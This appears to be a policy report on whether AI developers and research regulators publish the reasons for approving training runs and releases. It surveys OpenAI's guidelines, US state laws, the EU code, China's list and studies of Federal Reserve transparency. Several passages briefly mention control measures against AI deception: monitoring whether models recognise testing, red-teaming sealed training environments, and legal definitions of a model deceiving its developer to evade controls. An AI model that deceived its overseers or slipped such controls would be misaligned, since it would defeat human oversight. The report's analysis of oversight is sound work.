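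OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would:

- check the training data with both AI agents and people
- track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits beyond which work must stop
- have teams of models attack the sealed-off training environment to find its gaps
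- keep records of what agents do in a form that nobody can change
- run live monitoring that can alert a person on call and pause a training run.

According to thezvi's summary of the guidelines, a safety case would also include dissents in the form of "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that the training has gone wrong and explain why. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve it. Thezvi would also like the board and technical staff to approve it, so that one level of management doesn't hold all the power.

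OpenAI does not appear to have promised to publish such a document, which would give readers the approvers' positions, their reasons and the strongest objections. The summary mentions internal transparency for the safety cases, and lists public disclosure only under investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaves. A company could therefore follow these guidelines, write an excellent safety case and finish training without an incident, and publish nothing about the safety case.

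The proposed guidelines are also limited in scope. The Indian Express notes that they cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. They also would not cover a decision about pretraining, like the one Anthropic delayed.

In November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases, though outsiders may not be able to read them. It had also signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models during training and internal use. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these assessments are meant to complement the safety cases, and that one of the four, Apollo Research, will publish two reports. The reports should give the public some independent evidence about decisions that have no launch document, although OpenAI can ask for redactions.

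By December, the company's leaders were proposing that every developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model exceeds an agreed level of capability. InfoCom reports that they left open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments would play. They therefore haven't settled whether a company would show its evidence to the public, to a regulator or only to other developers.

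### Why the companies leave things out

OpenAI has clear reasons to omit some information, such as details of the software flaws it was still reporting when it published its post on Astra. It also says it generally keeps individual employment matters private, which helps explain why it hasn't published its case against the three researchers.

The post does not explain why it leaves out the reviewers' names, the advisory group's recommendation or any dissent over the Astra decision. OpenAI might say, as NIH did, that reviewers speak more freely in private. It might also worry that people angry about a controversial approval would threaten the reviewers named. But it could disclose whether the group recommended the release without identifying anyone.

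Competition is probably the main reason to keep training decisions private, because a training schedule can reveal when a new model will arrive. OpenAI has said that its pause set it back against competitors, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

That complaint also supports more disclosure. If every developer published the conditions under which it had approved or paused training, each would know more about how careful the others were. A company that was the only one to publish would give its rivals useful information and might get none in return, so it has a reason to wait for a common rule.

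OpenAI has published some competitively sensitive data without delay, including figures showing how its models have improved over time at predicting text. It hopes these figures could become part of a common measure of progress. But they come from the company's internal code, and InfoCom reports that outsiders can't verify them.

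## What does the law require AI developers and regulators to publish?

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and a summary of each new model's risk assessment. None of them requires a developer to explain why it decided to release the model. The European Union's code of practice does ask for that explanation, but companies give it to a regulator. China publishes a list of AI services that its officials have cleared, but gives no reasons.

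Of the three state laws, only California's is in force as of early December 2026. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

### What California makes developers publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These duties concern "catastrophic risk", defined as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

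A large developer must publish a framework that covers ten topics. One is how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. This is the closest the law comes to requiring developers to publish approval decisions, but it covers only the procedure. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI's promise to do the same therefore partly restates its legal duty.

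The second document is a transparency report, due by the time the developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework.

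A system card that includes this information counts as a transparency report, so the law mostly made an existing practice mandatory. California's legislators acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all the reporting was consistent or sufficient.

A company could meet these requirements without naming the people who approved the release or mentioning that some of them had objected. It could report its test results without explaining why it found the remaining risk acceptable. If it does give reasons, they are subject to the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

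The transparency report is due only when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available for someone outside the company to use. So SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish a report when it restarted its large training run in August, or when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. In the federal AI review, trusted partners can use a model before the public does, and this may count as deployment. Giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation doesn't count, but a power company that uses a model to strengthen its defences is probably doing more than evaluating it. If so, the report would be due when the first partners get access.

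### What only the state sees

California officials receive some information about models that companies haven't released. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know.

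Incident reports are confidential too. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised totals.

That report may be short, because the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, as well as cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The July attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in this way.

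Employees who assess these risks can report a danger to the authorities, and the law protects them from retaliation. Their reports are exempt from public disclosure, though California's attorney general must produce an annual summary without names. The protection covers a reviewer who believes a release would be catastrophic, but it may not cover one who only thinks the tests were too weak. The transparency report doesn't have to include either objection.

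### Redactions and omissions

SB 53 lets a developer remove passages from a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the full text for five years.

California's test for redactions is stricter than the one in the U.S. government's 2026 policy on pathogen research, where a possible risk is enough. A Californian developer has to show that a redaction was necessary, and its explanation is a little like the index that the White House had to produce for its AI framework. However, the developer makes the first judgement about what to redact and doesn't need permission to publish a redacted version.

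The rule also has a gap because developers have to justify only what they redact, and most of the transparency report consists of summaries. A developer can leave an awkward test result out of a summary without redacting anything. The omission might be illegal if it made the report materially misleading, but readers would see no redaction and no explanation.

### New York's power to ask for more

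New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amendment that rewrote it, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act is close to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as using the same core template.

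The New York State Assembly's version of the amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires the same public documents and confidential reports on internal use, and allows redactions on the same grounds. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the topics in their framework, whereas SB 53 does not include the words "in detail". They also have only 72 hours to report an incident.

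The more important difference is that New York can add to the list of documents without passing another law. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could try to require developers to publish their reasons for a release. But the bill's examples, such as information after an incident, are more modest, and a developer might argue in court that a duty to give reasons went too far.

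New York will also publish a list of large developers. A company must file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts. The state doesn't use it to judge whether a model is safe, so filing it is not the same as getting a licence.

### Illinois and its auditors

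Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require an annual independent audit of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying only on what developers write about themselves.

The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The official text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also delays the duty to publish a framework until 2028. The delay will make little difference to companies that already publish one for California.

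The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law, but the developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report has to include:

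- whether the developer substantially complied with the law's transparency requirements
- any material deviation, with an explanation and the rationale for it
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including the authority of the senior staff responsible for them
- the audit's methods, the people who carried it out and their conflicts of interest.

Outsiders may therefore learn more about the people who audited a company than about those who approved its model.

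The second item could occasionally reveal a reason for an approval. A developer must comply with its own framework, so if it released a model without a safeguard the framework required, the auditor would have to report this and explain the rationale. The developer could redact the explanation on the usual grounds, and the public might not read it until long after the release because the audits are annual. Still, this is the only part of the three state laws that might require a developer to account publicly for a particular decision to go ahead.

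If the developer followed its framework, the audit will reveal much less about the decision, because the auditor checks compliance with rules the developer wrote. A developer with lenient rules could pass the audit and still have released a dangerous model.

The developer will send state officials the same redacted copy of the audit that the public sees, and officials can request access only to a version with permitted redactions. But the law also exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but members of the public can't sue under the Act.

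### Will audits under the White House accord be public?

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. The companies have promised to use outside auditors, but they have not promised to publish the results.

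The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's main provisions. Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, and an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they are "operating as intended". An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports. The quoted provisions include nothing about sending the reports to the government or the public.

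The accord's audits are supposed to test whether a company's controls work during training as well as after release, while an Illinois auditor checks whether the company has met its transparency duties and followed its own rules. People who want to know whether a training run was safe to continue would probably learn more from the accord's reports, if they could read them.

A company could publish its reports anyway, and OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research shows that outside evaluators can release some of their findings. But the reports might be hard to compare, because the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies plan to meet to agree on standards, and they accept that turning some of these steps into law may make sense.

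### Could Congress override the state laws?

No federal law has overridden the three state laws, although Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have tried several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add one to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That December, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, but the order could not repeal those laws.

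In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In return, large developers would have had to publish a framework and, before each release, the risks they assessed, the results and the steps they took in response. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), licensed auditors would have checked compliance every six months, with full access to records and staff.

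The public would therefore have kept most of what SB 53 provides for three years. After that, both the freeze on state laws and the federal duties would have expired unless Congress renewed them. New York would probably have lost its power to add publication requirements. Illinois's published audit reports would also have been at risk, since a federal audit would not fully replace them unless the public could read it.

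The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act, the bill on severe risks, would set national standards for transparency and audits and has five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and said the bills could be combined for a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

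The November election made the original plan less likely to succeed. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan is reworking the bill so that it would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. She may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement, which could make some training decisions public. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

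Illinois has already planned for a federal law. Its Act lets a developer comply by following federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent, provided those rules include comparable independent audits. The conditions for designation don't expressly require the federal audit reports to be public.

### Europe's full report and public summary

The European Union asks developers for more of their reasoning than any American state does. Under the AI Act of 2024, companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk. They can show compliance by following the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta declined. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the Act, but it can show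 compliance in another way and isn't bound by the code's publication rules.

Signatories write a model report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report contains the risk assessment, the safeguards and reports from outside evaluators. It also has to include a detailed justification of the remaining risks, like the one OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework calls for. Finally, it has to explain how the company decided to proceed, including whether outsiders influenced the decision. The report therefore covers the evidence, the rationale and part of the deliberations that would make up a decision record.

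Companies should normally give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, redacting only what national security law requires them to. Some may take up to 15 more working days if they provide an interim report first.

Signatories to the code agree to publish summaries of their framework and model reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a model report gives a high-level description of the results and safeguards. A company can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information and, unlike SB 53, the code doesn't require it to explain the removals. A company also doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

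Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain, to protect trade secrets, public and national security, and inspections and audits, among other interests. A separate 2001 regulation lets people request documents from EU institutions, but it has exceptions for similar interests, some of which do not apply if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

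The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a month before OpenAI released Astra. The public documents from that release are OpenAI's system card, its post on the decision and its Frontier Governance Framework, all of which an American reader would see too. Any model report on Astra would have gone to the AI Office. The code doesn't require the office to list the reports it receives, so outsiders can't easily count them or notice that one is missing.

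### China's list of cleared services

In China, officials give something close to a public approval. Under interim rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before it can lawfully offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Although the process is called "filing", it works much like a licence.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, publishes a list of the AI services that have completed the clearance process. The list had 302 services by the end of 2024 and has grown since. Each entry gives the service's name, the company, its province and the date. Users can check whether a particular chatbot has clearance, which they can't do from the developer lists that New York and Illinois are planning.

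The list contains no reasons, test results or conditions. It also leaves out rejected and pending services, so it doesn't show how often companies fail. Some of the criteria are public in a 2024 technical standard, which covers 31 types of risk and requires at least 90% of a sample of a model's answers to be acceptable. But the standard is mainly about the content of training data and answers, including political content, so an entry on the list reveals little about whether anyone checked if the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

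### The decision record under each regime

The table compares these laws with the nine parts of a decision record. California and New York share a column because their public documents are nearly the same. The Illinois column shows what that state's audits add.

| Part of the record | California and New York | Added by Illinois's audits | EU code of practice | China's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
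| That a review took place | Public at release | Annual check on compliance | AI Office told; public if a summary is necessary | Public, with a date |
| Subject | Model named | Developer's compliance | Model described to the AI Office | Service and company named |
| Reviewers | Only how far outsiders were involved | Auditors named, unless redacted | AI Office told of outside influence on the decision | Regulator only |
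| Criteria | Public in the framework | None | Full framework to the AI Office; summary public if necessary | Partly public in a standard |
| Evidence | Summary public | Audit methods and the type of material examined | Full report to the AI Office; high-level results in any public summary | Not public |
| Outcome | Clear from the release; refusals not covered | None | Clear from the release; refusals not covered | Clearances only |
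| Conditions | General restrictions on use | Recommendations to the developer | Safeguards, in outline in any public summary | Not public |
| Rationale | No specific duty | Reasons for material deviations | AI Office only | Not public |
| Dissent | No duty | No duty | No specific duty | Not public |

The disclosures in the American and European columns are companies' assessments of their own models. Regulators in California, New York, Illinois and the EU don't have to approve a model before its release, so they have no approval decisions to explain. A law that only required them to publish their reasons for approving models would lead to no new disclosures.

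Lawmakers would have to require developers to give reasons under these systems. The EU code shows that this is practical, since its signatories have already agreed to write a justification for each model. California could ask for a public version of the same document under its existing redaction rules.

China issues official decisions, and its regulator could add a sentence of explanation to each entry. The US federal AI review might also produce something like an approval, although Executive Order 14409 doesn't call it one.

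If a model poses a serious risk, the European Commission can ask the company to restrict or withdraw it, and can fine the company if it doesn't comply. The EU treaties require the Commission to state its reasons for a fine, but Article 78 of the AI Act could still keep some of those reasons from the public.

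## Does publishing decisions make reviewers more careful or the public more trusting?

Supporters of publishing approval decisions expect it to make reviewers more careful and the public more trusting. The evidence about reviewers is mixed but fairly encouraging. When the US Federal Reserve began publishing transcripts of its interest-rate meetings, newer committee members seem to have prepared better, but they also disagreed less. The evidence about trust is weaker. Publishing the reasons for decisions sometimes raises public trust a little, but openness can also lower it.

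Publishing decisions could make reviewers more careful without making the public more trusting, or the reverse. A careful panel might publish an excellent risk analysis that frightens readers, and a well-written blog post might win trust for a company whose review was careless.

Publication should improve decisions because reviewers would need reasons that hold up when outsiders check them. If a panel approved one experiment and refused a similar one, readers could ask what the difference was. If an approved project went wrong, the record would show which assumption had failed, and later reviewers could avoid the same mistake. This argument would be wrong if panels that published their reasons overlooked as many hazards as panels that didn't, or if reviewers just wrote vaguer reasons and held the real debate off the record.

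The reasons to expect an effect on trust are more varied. According to de Fine Licht's 2014 political science thesis, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, openness might improve decisions, seem fairer than secrecy, help people understand a decision, or make them feel they can hold someone to account. GAO relied on this general idea when it wrote that sharing information about pathogen reviews would increase public trust. Researchers can test it by giving information to a randomly chosen group and checking whether that group trusts the decision-makers more than the other participants do.

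A fall in trust doesn't always mean disclosure has failed. If a panel approved something for a bad reason, people who read the reason ought to trust the panel less.

### What the Federal Reserve's rate-setters learned in 1993

The Federal Open Market Committee, made up of the seven Federal Reserve governors and the presidents of the twelve regional banks, sets US interest rates. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) explain in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* that staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and that members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open, most members learned that typed transcripts of all those meetings still existed. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended this to new ones.

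Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought they were speaking privately with what they said once they knew the public would read it. The change surprised most members and had nothing to do with how well their debates were going, so it comes close to an experiment.

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee, had told Congress that he wanted the discussions to stay private. He said that members often tried out half-formed ideas and then dropped them, and that publication might turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

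Meade and Stasavage tested a version of this worry in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). For 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997, they recorded how often members disagreed with Greenspan's proposals during the discussion, even if those members later voted for them. Members voiced less disagreement after 1993, which suggests they became more reluctant to stand out. But the economy also changed during those years, so members may have had less to disagree about.

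To deal with this problem, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with experienced ones at the same meetings. They started from a standard economic model of people who care about their professional reputations. In a simplified version, the reward for extra effort depends on the fraction *h* / (*H* + *h*), where *h* is how clearly outsiders can judge a person's work and *H* is how much they already know about that person's ability. To illustrate, if *h* is 1, the fraction is a half for a newcomer with an *H* of 1 and a tenth for a veteran with an *H* of 9. Publishing transcripts raises *h*, which should affect newcomers most because outsiders know least about them.

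Newcomers also have more reason to conform. Someone unsure of their ability may prefer to be wrong with everyone else. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, once said that a young, career-minded bank president with a family to feed "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors".

The researchers used software to sort the words spoken at 149 meetings between 1987 and 2006 into topics. After 1993, meetings became less interactive and more scripted, and members used more numbers. Newcomers changed more than veterans. In the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare for weeks, newcomers cited more figures and covered more topics. In the discussion of interest rates, where they have to react to the chair's view, they spoke less often, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Newcomers apparently prepared more but also conformed more readily.

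Some of the disagreement may also have moved outside the meetings. Governors cast 208 dissenting votes from 1957 to 2013, but Calomiris (2020) notes that only four of these came between 1994 and 2013, out of 76 dissents in total. He argues that members negotiate potentially embarrassing disagreements before they meet. One former governor recalled that the chair used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. The published transcripts contain little about such conversations.

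Publication can't fully explain the united votes, though. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025) attributes them to the chair's unusual power over the committee. Private meetings don't seem to explain the other changes either, since Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects among the regional presidents alone, who work outside Washington and have fewer chances to talk to the chair in private.

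### Did the committee make better decisions?

Less dissent would be a bad sign if members were keeping useful doubts to themselves. To weigh this against the extra preparation, Hansen and colleagues measured whose topics other members later took up. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, particularly with Greenspan, and the researchers concluded that the gain from preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. But a newcomer with a striking statistic can influence a discussion without improving the decision.

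Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to estimate how often members recommended the right policy. They built a mathematical model of a committee whose members have their own leanings, imperfect information and reputations to protect, and fitted it to records from 1970 to 2008. Openness reduced dissent on average, as earlier studies had found, but it also raised the estimated chance of a correct recommendation, mainly because members suppressed their biases to look competent and impartial. For example, a member who nearly always wants lower rates may hold back when outsiders are watching, which may improve the decision.

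The estimate depends heavily on the model, because nobody has a list of which recommendations were correct. Openness also did better than secrecy in recessions but worse in booms. It did better overall if we treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Few people would do that for a pathogen panel, where refusing a safe experiment loses some knowledge but approving an unsafe one could kill many people. Even if openness reduced the total number of mistakes, we would want to know which kind it prevented.

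### Candour and FOIA's Exemption 5

Officials in many parts of government share Greenspan's worry. NIH gave the same reason for closing its reviews of bird-flu research, and Congress accepted a version of it when it passed FOIA. The law's Exemption 5 lets an agency withhold memos and letters within or between agencies if it wouldn't have to hand them to an opponent in a lawsuit. For expert reviewers, the most important part of the exemption is the deliberative process privilege, which protects records that are part of the discussion leading up to a decision.

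In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the Freedom of Information Act exemption protects advice officials give before a decision, but not documents explaining a decision the agency has made. The court reasoned that officials need to speak frankly before a decision, but it couldn't see how publishing the final explanation would make them less frank if the earlier advice stayed private. It also thought the public had a strong interest in knowing the reasons an agency actually acted on. An earlier memo also loses its protection if the agency expressly adopts it as its explanation.

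The exemption has other limits. Agencies usually have to release factual passages that they can separate from the advice. Since 2016, they have also had to show that they reasonably foresee harm from a release, and they can't use the privilege for records that were at least 25 years old when requested. The exemption permits secrecy but doesn't require it, so an agency can publish a panel's analysis unless another law forbids it.

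The court's distinction works less well when one body gives the reasons and another makes the decision. The HHS review group only made recommendations, and its replacement will also only advise. In another 1975 case, the Supreme Court treated reports from boards without the power to decide as part of the deliberations. A funding agency could therefore follow a panel's recommendation without adopting its reasoning, and then argue that the panel's report is exempt. FOIA wouldn't require the agency to write its own explanation, so the public might not see any official reasons for the decision.

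The White House has claimed three exemptions for its AI framework. One of them, Exemption 5, also looks like a poor fit if officials now use the framework to review models, because courts generally don't let agencies use that exemption to hide the rules they actually follow.

Publication made discussion at the Fed stiffer, even with a five-year delay. Members' reputations last longer than that, so a delay may do little to reassure someone who worries about how their career will look later. Greenspan was partly right that publication would reduce candour, but he seems to have been wrong that it would prevent the committee from functioning effectively.

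### Do people trust decisions more when they see the reasons?

In experiments on this question, people usually read a short account of a decision and then answer questions about it. In *When does transparency generate legitimacy?* (2014), De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues used the example of a school introducing new rules of conduct. Some participants learned the reasons for the rules, while others learned how the deliberations had gone.

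An earlier version of the research, *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (2011), reports that people were more willing to accept the process if they learned the reasons for the decision, even when the decision-makers had met behind closed doors and explained themselves only afterwards. Opening up the whole debate worked better only when the participants came close to an ideal of respectful and rational argument, which most real committees probably don't sustain for long.

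School rules are fairly low-stakes, though. De Fine Licht (2014), in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, argues that openness does less good when officials have to trade human life or well-being against something else. Her experiment had more than 1,000 participants, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014). In her thesis, which draws on five experiments, she reports that openness can even have a negative effect when decisions concern life and death. People may dislike watching officials weigh lives against other benefits, as an honest risk-benefit analysis of a pandemic pathogen would require, even if they accept that someone has to do it.

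Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (2019), surveyed 1,546 Dutch adults about the regulators of schools, health care and financial markets. A control group read only a general description of one regulator. The others read that it had given a rule-breaker a second chance and later imposed a penalty. Some of them also read how the regulator had made its decision, why, or both.

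People who read about the decisions trusted the regulator more, but the information explained only about 2% of the variation in trust. The increase was clear for the education and health inspectorates but not for the financial regulator. Across all three, learning the reasons raised trust no more than learning only the decision. Reasons raised trust further only for the education inspectorate, which participants also thought had the most difficult decision.

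This suggests that explanations help most with hard cases, which is encouraging for panels that review dangerous research. The financial result is less encouraging, because the researchers suspect that openness works less well in abstract and technical fields, and virology and AI testing are at least as technical as finance. Only 28% of participants said they had a reasonably good idea of what the financial regulator does, compared with 59% for the education inspectorate. Participants also agreed more with the penalty than with the second chance. A panel that lets a risky experiment go ahead is being lenient in a similar way, so people may like its decision less.

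Openness clearly damaged trust in government in some of the experiments in *A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013). The study recruited 381 students in the Netherlands and 279 in South Korea and ran three experiments in each country. Students visited web pages about how a government had reached a decision, what its policy was or how well the policy had worked, while control groups saw no page. All the students then rated the government's competence, honesty and concern for citizens on a five-point scale.

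In South Korea, students who read a full account of the decision-making rated the government's competence 0.93 points lower than the control group did. Balanced information about the policy lowered the rating by about 0.4 points, and news of poor results lowered it by 1.06. News of good results didn't raise it. The Dutch students hardly reacted to any of this information. Openness didn't significantly change how honest the government seemed in either country, which is surprising, since one would expect openness to demonstrate honesty more than any other quality.

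The researchers think culture explains part of the difference, because Koreans may expect more of people in authority and be more disappointed by signs of weakness. But the Dutch students read about local air pollution and the Koreans about national policy on identity theft, so the topics might explain it instead. The Korean test of decision-making also compared only a few dozen students, all from top universities.

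In two survey experiments, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (*Latent transparency and trust in government*) told people about their rights under FOIA to test whether knowing they could read government records would reassure them, even if they read none. This either made no difference to their trust in government agencies or lowered it slightly.

The overall evidence is a little more positive. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022), a meta-analysis of 49 studies, found an average effect of openness on trust of 0.13, which is small by the usual conventions. The effect was weaker for openness about decision-making, and the studies vary in quality. Ripamonti, in a thesis reviewing this literature, notes that the most positive results tend to come from surveys that ask the same people how open their government is and how much they trust it. Someone who likes the government may rate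 it highly on both. Experiments avoid this problem, and their results are more ambiguous.

The experiments may still not measure one benefit of publishing a decision on time. They compare people who receive information with people who don't, but neither group finds out that something was kept secret. In 2019, critics were angry about the bird-flu approvals partly because they had to learn of them from a reporter. Prompt publication can prevent that kind of anger even if the document persuades nobody.

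### O'Neill's objection

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill questioned whether more trust is the right goal. She argued that openness can end secrecy, but that deception harms trust more than secrecy does, and people can deceive in public. Someone who knows that everything they write will be published may write something bland or slightly misleading. Readers may then have far more documents but no better way to tell which to believe.

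Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2016), in *Transparency and Trust in Government*, count O'Neill among the "pessimists" who doubt that openness will restore trust. But she still wanted people to have information they could check and question, so that they could trust those who deserve it.

On this view, the result of the school experiment is a little worrying. People became more willing to accept a closed-door process once they had heard reasons for its decision, even though they couldn't check whether these were the real reasons, or good ones. A company could gain the same acceptance for a reckless release by writing persuasive reasons. Readers of OpenAI's post on Astra were also largely unable to check the reasons it gave. To meet O'Neill's standard, a reviewer who judged the safeguards sufficient would publish the estimate behind that judgement and explain what would change it.

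The Fed's experience only partly supports her. Members became more scripted, but what they read out seems to have contained more information than before.

### From interest rates to rare disasters

A panel that reviews dangerous experiments or AI models differs from the Fed's committee in ways that make the benefits and drawbacks of publication hard to predict.

| | Federal Reserve committee | Panel reviewing dangerous research or AI |
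|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | Eight regular meetings a year | Often very few; the HHS group reviewed four projects in about seven years |
| Evidence of a mistake | Inflation and jobs figures, within a few years | Perhaps none, since most bad approvals would not lead to a disaster |
| Chance to correct it | The next meeting | Possibly none after a virus escapes or a company releases a model's code |
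| Public before transcripts | Votes and minutes | Sometimes not even the outcome |

The last row is probably the most important. The Fed already published minutes before 1993, so the studies measure what happened when it also began publishing a nearly complete record of who said what. They don't show that publishing a summary of the reasons makes people less frank, so they give little support to an agency that wants to keep its reasons secret.

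Published reasons are more valuable because disasters are rare. If nine out of ten reckless approvals end without an accident, outsiders can learn very little about a reviewer from the outcome. In the reputation model, *h* is then close to zero, and reviewers have little incentive to work harder. Publishing the reasons would let other experts judge the reviewer's reasoning, as long as some of them read it.

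Publishing decisions could also make reviewers too cautious, because a panel will be notorious if it approves a study that causes a disaster, but will probably face no criticism for blocking a useful vaccine study. Publishing the reasons for refusals too would make mistaken refusals easier to notice. Inside an AI company, reviewers are more likely to feel pressure to approve, since a delayed launch has an obvious cost and colleagues will know who caused it.

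Conformity could do more damage on these panels than at the Fed. If the only virologist on a panel keeps quiet about a hazard, nobody else may spot it, and the panel may not get another chance to correct the mistake. Panel members may also depend on each other for grants or jobs. These are good reasons to keep the discussion itself private, at least while members are still forming their views.

The evidence somewhat favours publishing reasons while keeping deliberations closed. At the Fed, the drawbacks came from publishing the debate word for word, and in the school experiment, giving reasons alone usually made people more accepting. But no experiment described here tested an expert panel deciding whether to allow a rare and severe risk.

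A closed discussion also lets a panel present more agreement than it had. At the Fed under Greenspan, members disagreed much more often in discussion than in votes, so a unanimous vote could hide serious doubts. When a panel publishes its reasons, it should therefore answer the strongest objection anyone raised, even if that person voted yes.

A funding agency or an AI company could test fairly cheaply whether publication makes reviewers more careful. It could give several panels the same mock proposals with planted hazards, tell half the panels that it will publish their reasons, and count the hazards each panel finds.

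## Can a published approval help someone do harm?

A published approval could help someone do harm, but most of the risk comes from a few parts of the decision record. The evidence may include a laboratory method that someone could copy, or a way around an AI model's safeguards that the company hasn't fixed yet. The criteria, the outcome and a general account of the reasons would usually help an attacker much less. The main exception is an experiment so unusual that the idea alone would be useful to an attacker.

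### Details, ideas and attention

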